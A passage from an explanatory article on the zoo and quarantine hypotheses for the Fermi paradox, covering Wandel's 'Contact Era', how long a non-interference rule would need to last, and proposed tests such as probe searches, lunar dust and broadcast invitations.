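The rule must also have held long before human civilization began. The contact threshold covers only the few thousand years since then, and Webb asks why nobody colonized Earth much earlier, when it had only single-celled life.

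Wandel (2022), in *The Fermi Paradox revisited*, offers a way to shorten the period that needs explaining. He supposes that planets with life are common and that civilizations with limited resources do not bother to visit them all. What attracts them is technology, and in particular radio. Our first broadcasts able to escape into space date from the 1930s, so few civilizations can have heard them. If we allow 100 years for a signal to travel out and a probe to travel back at a fraction β of the speed of light, the probe can have started no further away than

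100 / (1 + 1/β) light years.

For a probe at a tenth of the speed of light, this is about 9 light years. Wandel then calculates a "Contact Era", the time after a civilization's first broadcasts when a visit or a reply becomes likely. For fewer than 100,000 civilizations spread evenly across the galaxy, it begins after roughly

100,000 × (1 + 1/β) / √N years.

With 10,000 civilizations, we should expect a radio message after about 2,000 years and a probe traveling at a tenth of the speed of light after about 11,000 years.

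Wandel's proposal does not require extraterrestrials to hide, because on his account almost none of them know we are here. In 2024, Ian Crawford and Dirk Schulze-Makuch considered whether it could rescue the zoo hypothesis. According to Centauri Dreams' *Can the ‘Zoo Hypothesis’ Be Saved?* (2024), extraterrestrials interested mainly in technological societies would have to enforce non-interference for only a few hundred or a few thousand years, which would be far easier for a community of independent civilizations.

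But Wandel assumes civilizations have not explored or settled everywhere, whereas Kuiper and Morris's quarantine applies to a galaxy in which they have. Settlers who reached our neighbourhood 100 million years ago would not have needed radio broadcasts to find the Earth. They may have had to hide only since we built telescopes, but they would have had to refrain from settling here for as long as they had been nearby. Crawford and Schulze-Makuch make this point in reply. The rules may have had to hold since the first colonizers appeared, which could mean billions of years if civilizations are common.

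The rule's chance of surviving depends heavily on how long it has to last. Suppose, again purely as an illustration, that there is a 1 per cent chance in every million years that someone breaks it. The probability that it survives is then 0.9999 over 10,000 years, but about one in 80 billion over 2.5 billion years. Crawford and Schulze-Makuch allow that supernovae and other hazards may have kept the galaxy from supporting widespread civilizations until the last few billion years, but that does not shorten the period enough to make the rule likely to survive.

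A rule against settling living planets might be easier to keep than these figures imply, because settlers would give up little. Webb reports Fogg's estimate that only 0.6 per cent of stars have a life-bearing planet, which is about one system in 170. Even if settlers took over most living planets and spared a few, species like ours would arise only on the spared ones, and each would find that its planet had an undisturbed history. Earth's history is therefore compatible with a rule that failed almost everywhere else. Forgan makes a related concession in his 2011 article, arguing that the zoo hypothesis is defensible only on such anthropic grounds, since a few among a great many galaxies might have the unusual history it requires. But this selection effect explains only why Earth was spared, and the settlers who took the other planets should still be visible today.

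### Why hiding remains an option

Despite these objections, Crawford and Schulze-Makuch conclude by elimination that it is "the zoo hypothesis or nothing". Crawford, quoted in *After all of this time searching for aliens* (2024), expects technological life to be so transformative that we should see evidence of it unless it is hiding. David Viewing offered almost the same choice in 1975. In his version, either such life is rare or someone has artificially preserved our region of space in a natural state.

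Explanations in which all civilizations destroy themselves or stay at home also depend on uniform behaviour, but they include nobody who could stop an exception. Members of a quarantine could at least try to stop a dissenter, which gives the quarantine hypothesis an advantage over the other explanations based on behaviour. It does not rule out the possibility that the galaxy is only partly settled and the Sun happens to lie in a gap, which would not require anyone to follow a rule.

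Crawford and Schulze-Makuch disagree about which of their two options is true. Schulze-Makuch favours the zoo because he cannot believe that humanity is so rare, and because he thinks some reports of unidentified aerial phenomena might involve extraterrestrials, though he calls this speculative. Crawford thinks it more likely that there are no extraterrestrial civilizations to hide. By 2026 he was rejecting the idea of a crowded galaxy because he saw no reason why many independent species would all follow the same rule and respect the zoo. He concluded that technological species are probably rare because some step in their evolution is very improbable. His objection is much weaker if a single early civilization and its descendants control the galaxy, but then technological life would need to have arisen only once before us.

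## What the hypothesis predicts and how it could be tested

Kuiper and Morris thought we might detect two kinds of signal in a colonized galaxy. We would need only an existing antenna to detect a signal aimed at the Earth. The other kind would be aimed at an outpost, probe or relay station in the Solar System, and our chance of detecting it would depend on how the senders coded their messages. A larger collecting area would not help much with either, so a costly array could wait.

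The hypothesis predicts that we will find no signal meant for us while the quarantine lasts, though we might by chance detect the observers themselves or their messages. Observers stationed near the Earth would presumably report to somebody, and our telescopes might pick up some of the signals sent to or from them. These would be hard to recognize, because an efficient code removes the patterns from a message and makes it look like random noise to anyone who does not know the code.

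Nobody has found a beacon so far. Villarroel, Watters and colleagues (2025) summarize the radio results in *A Cost-Effective Search for Extraterrestrial Probes in the Solar System*. One survey concluded that fewer than 0.1 per cent of the star systems within 50 parsecs (about 160 light years) have a transmitter more powerful than about 10¹³ watts in the band it covered. A later survey of a wider band found none above about 10¹² watts. Both limits assume that the transmitter is always on and either broadcasts in all directions or points at the Earth.

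An empty galaxy would produce the same silence as a quarantine. Someone might start by giving equal odds to an empty galaxy, a quarantined Earth and a galaxy whose inhabitants are trying to attract our attention. If a search with a 50 per cent chance of detecting the attention-seekers finds nothing, the probabilities become 40, 40 and 20 per cent. Quarantine is now more likely than before, but still only as likely as an empty galaxy, and more failed searches of this kind would not change that. A message addressed to us would count against a quarantine still in force. Overheard alien communications would favour quarantine over an empty galaxy, but they could also come from aliens who are indifferent to us.

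### Is the hypothesis testable?

Ball predicted in 1973 that "we shall never find them because they do not want to be found" (quoted in Felton, 2023, *The Zoo Hypothesis*). He added that the aliens would have the technology to stay hidden, and he called his hypothesis "falsifiable, but not, in principle, confirmable".

If astronauts found a working probe inside an asteroid with its instruments trained on the Earth, the discovery would refute Ball's prediction, but it would also convince nearly everyone of the more interesting part of his hypothesis, that aliens had been watching us in silence. We could confirm the quarantine version if the aliens ended the quarantine and told us about it, but they would decide when.

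*On the likelihood of non-terrestrial artifacts in the Solar System* (Haqq-Misra and Kopparapu, 2011) divides the zoo hypothesis into an untestable version and a testable one. In the untestable version, an advanced civilization deliberately conceals itself. Haqq-Misra and Kopparapu compare this version to a faith, since a believer can credit the aliens with whatever powers they need to stay unseen. The testable version involves no deliberate concealment. Small robotic probes may be in the Solar System, and we have not noticed them because we have not looked closely enough.

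It isn't clear which side of Haqq-Misra and Kopparapu's division Kuiper and Morris belong on. They wrote of civilizations "not attempting overt contact", which is compatible with leaving a probe where anyone with a good enough camera could see it. A search could find aliens who merely refrain from contacting us. If they also try to hide, whether a search could find them depends on how well they do it, and the division has no category for aliens who try to hide and fail.

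### Deardorff's leaky embargo

In 1986, James Deardorff proposed a "leaky" embargo, in which aliens avoid open contact but people sometimes glimpse them and report UFOs. This at least gives the hypothesis something to predict. Ćirković thinks writers turn to the leaky version because the ordinary zoo and interdict hypotheses offer no real testable predictions. He calls the connection with UFOs "clearly problematic" and thinks the weight of evidence is against their alien origin.

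Crawford gives three reasons for rejecting that origin. First, nothing links an unexplained sighting to extraterrestrials unless one assumes the link at the start. Second, the reports contain no persuasive evidence of alien technology. Third, if aliens were operating on the Earth today, the galaxy would have to be crowded, and there is no other evidence that it is. The first two reasons still apply to Deardorff's account, but the third carries little weight against it, because in his account the galaxy is crowded and its inhabitants are hiding.

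Ball would have had reason to welcome alien visitors, but he wrote in a note revised in 2004 that he thought UFOs had nothing to do with them. He said he would be delighted if someone proved him wrong, for example with a piece of a flying saucer. Such an object would refute the idea of a perfect embargo and support the idea of one that sometimes fails. Not finding one refutes neither idea, because a defender can always suppose that the embargo fails less often.

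### Searching the Solar System

Looking for the observers themselves means searching for their artefacts. Freitas estimated in 1983 that astronomers had examined only between 10⁻¹¹ and 10⁻⁵ of the volume in which probes might orbit. He also thought that 99.95 per cent of the Solar System's solid surface outside the Earth was unexplored for objects 1 to 10 metres across.

Haqq-Misra and Kopparapu made estimates for separate places in 2011, also for probes of 1 to 10 metres. Let s be the fraction of a place that people have searched at sufficient resolution without finding anything, and let Θ be the odds, before the search, that no probe is there. The probability that the place is free of probes is then

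P = Θ / (Θ + 1 − s).

With even odds at the start (Θ = 1), their estimates of s give these values:

| Place | Fraction searched, s | Probability of no probe, P |
|---|---|---|
| Earth | 0.7 to 1 | 0.77 to 1 |
| Moon | at most 0.5 | at most 0.67 |
| Mars | at most 0.1 | at most 0.53 |
| Asteroid and Kuiper belts | at most 0.001 | about 0.50 |

Searches up to 2011 had hardly changed the probability for the asteroid and Kuiper belts from its starting value. The probability for the Moon has presumably risen since then, because an orbiter was still mapping its surface at resolutions down to half a metre. Even a sharp image may not be enough, since a 10-metre satellite looks much like a 10-metre boulder. Haqq-Misra and Kopparapu suggest also checking for unusual temperatures and chemistry.

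The formula also shows why these searches are such a weak test of quarantine. If the observers have disguised their probes so well that no camera would recognize them, s stays at zero however much ground the cameras cover, and P doesn't change. A thorough search that found nothing would therefore be evidence only against observers who were careless about hiding their probes.

Villarroel and colleagues describe newer methods, most of which try to avoid confusion with human satellites. One is to search photographic plates taken before the first satellite was launched in 1957. On plates from 19 July 1952, three bright star-like points appear and then vanish within 50 minutes, and astronomers do not yet know why. Another method is to search inside the Earth's shadow, which is between 8 and 9 degrees in radius at the distance of geosynchronous satellites. Sunlight cannot glint off anything there,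 so a flash must be an object's own light. Villarroel and colleagues tried this on images from the Zwicky Transient Facility, a survey telescope in California, and found uncatalogued events near the centre of the shadow, which they offer as a proof of concept. To identify such an object, astronomers would have to observe it from two places at once to measure its distance, and take its spectrum.

The shadow method finds only objects that give off light, which hidden observers have good reason to avoid, so finding nothing would not count against the quarantine hypothesis. The significance of a discovery would depend on the object. A working probe that watches the Earth and ignores our signals would be strong evidence for observers who keep their distance. A probe that had been dead for 100 million years would show only that someone once came here, long before there was a human civilization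 to protect. Abandoned mines on an asteroid would count against a rule that put the whole Solar System off limits, but not against Kuiper and Morris's hypothesis, in which aliens object only to contact that would end our development.

### Asking for a reply

We could test the hypothesis by inviting any extraterrestrials already watching us to reply. Tough set up a website that asked them to get in touch, for instance by e-mail. João Pedro de Magalhães doubted that they could use the internet, since they would need a connection to a computer on Earth. In *A direct communication proposal to test the Zoo Hypothesis*, he proposed sending the invitation over ordinary radio and television, which anyone studying us from outside presumably monitors already. Many stations would repeat the message, ideally in several languages, and ask for an answer on the same frequencies. He argued that the invitation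 would add little risk because these broadcasts leak into space anyway.

A reply would show that the observers exist and are willing to talk, but De Magalhães accepted that one was unlikely. He suggested that a more advanced species might think our values make us unfit for conversation, or that our lives are too short for a slow one. Silence would be evidence only against versions of the hypothesis in which the aliens are waiting for us to speak first, and only if they had received the invitation. Haqq-Misra and Kopparapu mention such a threshold, where we must start a conversation with a nearby intelligent probe.

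The proposed message is also a poor test of the 1977 argument. It would tell the aliens that our civilization is in danger and would like to learn from older ones. In Kuiper and Morris's hypothesis, the aliens keep silent to avoid teaching us, so this is the request they would be most likely to refuse. An offer of something they did not know would suit them better, but it is hard to see how we could identify it or keep it from observers who already receive our broadcasts.

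### Dust on the Moon

Crawford suggests looking for tiny specks of alien debris, which a quarantine might be unable to stop. Any spacefaring civilization produces debris, as humans have done in only 70 years, and one that mined asteroids would produce far more. Light from its star would push the smallest specks into interstellar space. Some would eventually drift into the Solar System, even if their makers never came here and took care to conceal everything else. Crawford calls these specks Arkhipov particles, after the researcher who in the 1990s proposed looking for such debris.

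In *Micron-Scale Technosignatures*, Pinault, Lacki and colleagues (2026), including Crawford, work out what a search of lunar soil could establish. They calculate that durable grains about 0.3 micrometres in radius can survive for between 100 million and a billion years and travel thousands of light years. Most that reach the Moon hit it too fast to survive, because grains this small largely melt or vaporize above about 5 kilometres per second and the Moon moves around the Sun at 30 kilometres per second. The pressure of sunlight slows a few enough to survive the impact. The flux of these slow arrivals is between 0.02 and 0.3 per cent of the flux in interstellar space, depending on how fast the grains approach the Sun. Small impacts stir the surviving grains into the soil to a depth of roughly a metre over 4 billion years, so a column one metre deep should contain most of the record.

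If a complete search of one cubic metre found nothing, it would exclude scenarios in which Sun-like stars typically disperse more than about a tenth of the Earth's mass in durable artificial dust over the galaxy's history. That limit is about the mass of Mars, or some 250 times the mass of our asteroid belt, so settlers could grind every asteroid in a system like ours to dust and remain far below it. They might also avoid abandoning large amounts of material, as Foster, an earlier writer on artefacts, expected of advanced spacefarers in 1972.

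Searching lunar soil for alien particles also poses practical problems. The Apollo missions brought back 382 kilograms of lunar material, equivalent to a quarter to a third of a cubic metre of loose soil. Laboratories cannot yet examine a full cubic metre grain by grain, but Pinault and colleagues expect automated microscopes and image-recognition software to make this feasible. They report no artificial particles of alien origin. Searchers would have to rule out fragments of human spacecraft, and some alien materials might be unrecognizable after impact.

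Searching for industrial dust has an advantage over listening for signals, because a colonized galaxy should contain more of this dust than an empty one, whether or not its inhabitants wish to be seen. Finding none would count against a quarantine only if its members had been extraordinarily wasteful. Finding some would show that other technological civilizations have existed, but not that anyone is hiding now, since the dust could be very old and its makers extinct.

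### Living planets without technology

Crawford also points out that aliens would have difficulty hiding planets with rich biospheres. A planet like the Earth could in principle give rise to technological species dozens of times over a billion years or more. If astronomers found many such biospheres and no technology anywhere, they would have a hint that someone was concealing it. But they would find the same thing if complex life very rarely develops technology. Crawford acknowledges this ambiguity and thinks that interstellar probes may be needed to resolve it.

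If rich biospheres turned out to be very rare, quarantine would become less likely because fewer planets could have produced civilizations to take part in it, though one expanding civilization would still be enough. Ball, for different reasons, also recommended that anyone who wanted to do science related to extraterrestrials look for Earth-like planets and study the origin of life.

### What would count as passing the threshold?

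A long silence counts against the quarantine hypothesis only if its defenders say when the quarantine should end. De Magalhães describes the condition for contact as one or more "technological, intellectual or social milestones", which could be almost anything. If nobody has contacted us, a defender can say that we have not reached the milestone yet.

The quarantine hypothesis is easier to test if it specifies which milestone would end the quarantine. One proposal is that aliens will contact us once we begin broadcasting deliberately to the stars. Astronomers sent the Arecibo message towards a distant star cluster in 1974, and observers inside the Solar System would have known about it within hours or days. Nobody has replied in more than fifty years, so this version is probably wrong if such observers exist and answer promptly. The silence doesn't count against versions in which aliens are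 waiting for us to achieve light-speed travel or unite as a species, because we have done neither.

Kuiper and Morris give no date for their threshold, and we cannot check whether we have passed it without knowing what the aliens know. If it is equally likely to fall at any time in the 10,000 years after 1977, the chance of hearing nothing in the first fifty years is 99.5 per cent, so the silence since the article appeared is almost no evidence against the hypothesis. If the threshold instead had to fall within a century of 1977, the chance would be 50 per cent, and the same silence would have halved the odds that the hypothesis is true.

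A defender could make a firmer prediction, for example that contact will come within a thousand years of our completing fundamental physics. By then, alien knowledge would preempt far fewer of our own discoveries. The prediction might rest on a mistaken view of what aliens value, but it could be shown to be false. Without a prediction stated beforehand, nobody could tell whether a message marked the end of a quarantine or was a first call from a distant civilization that had only just picked up our broadcasts.
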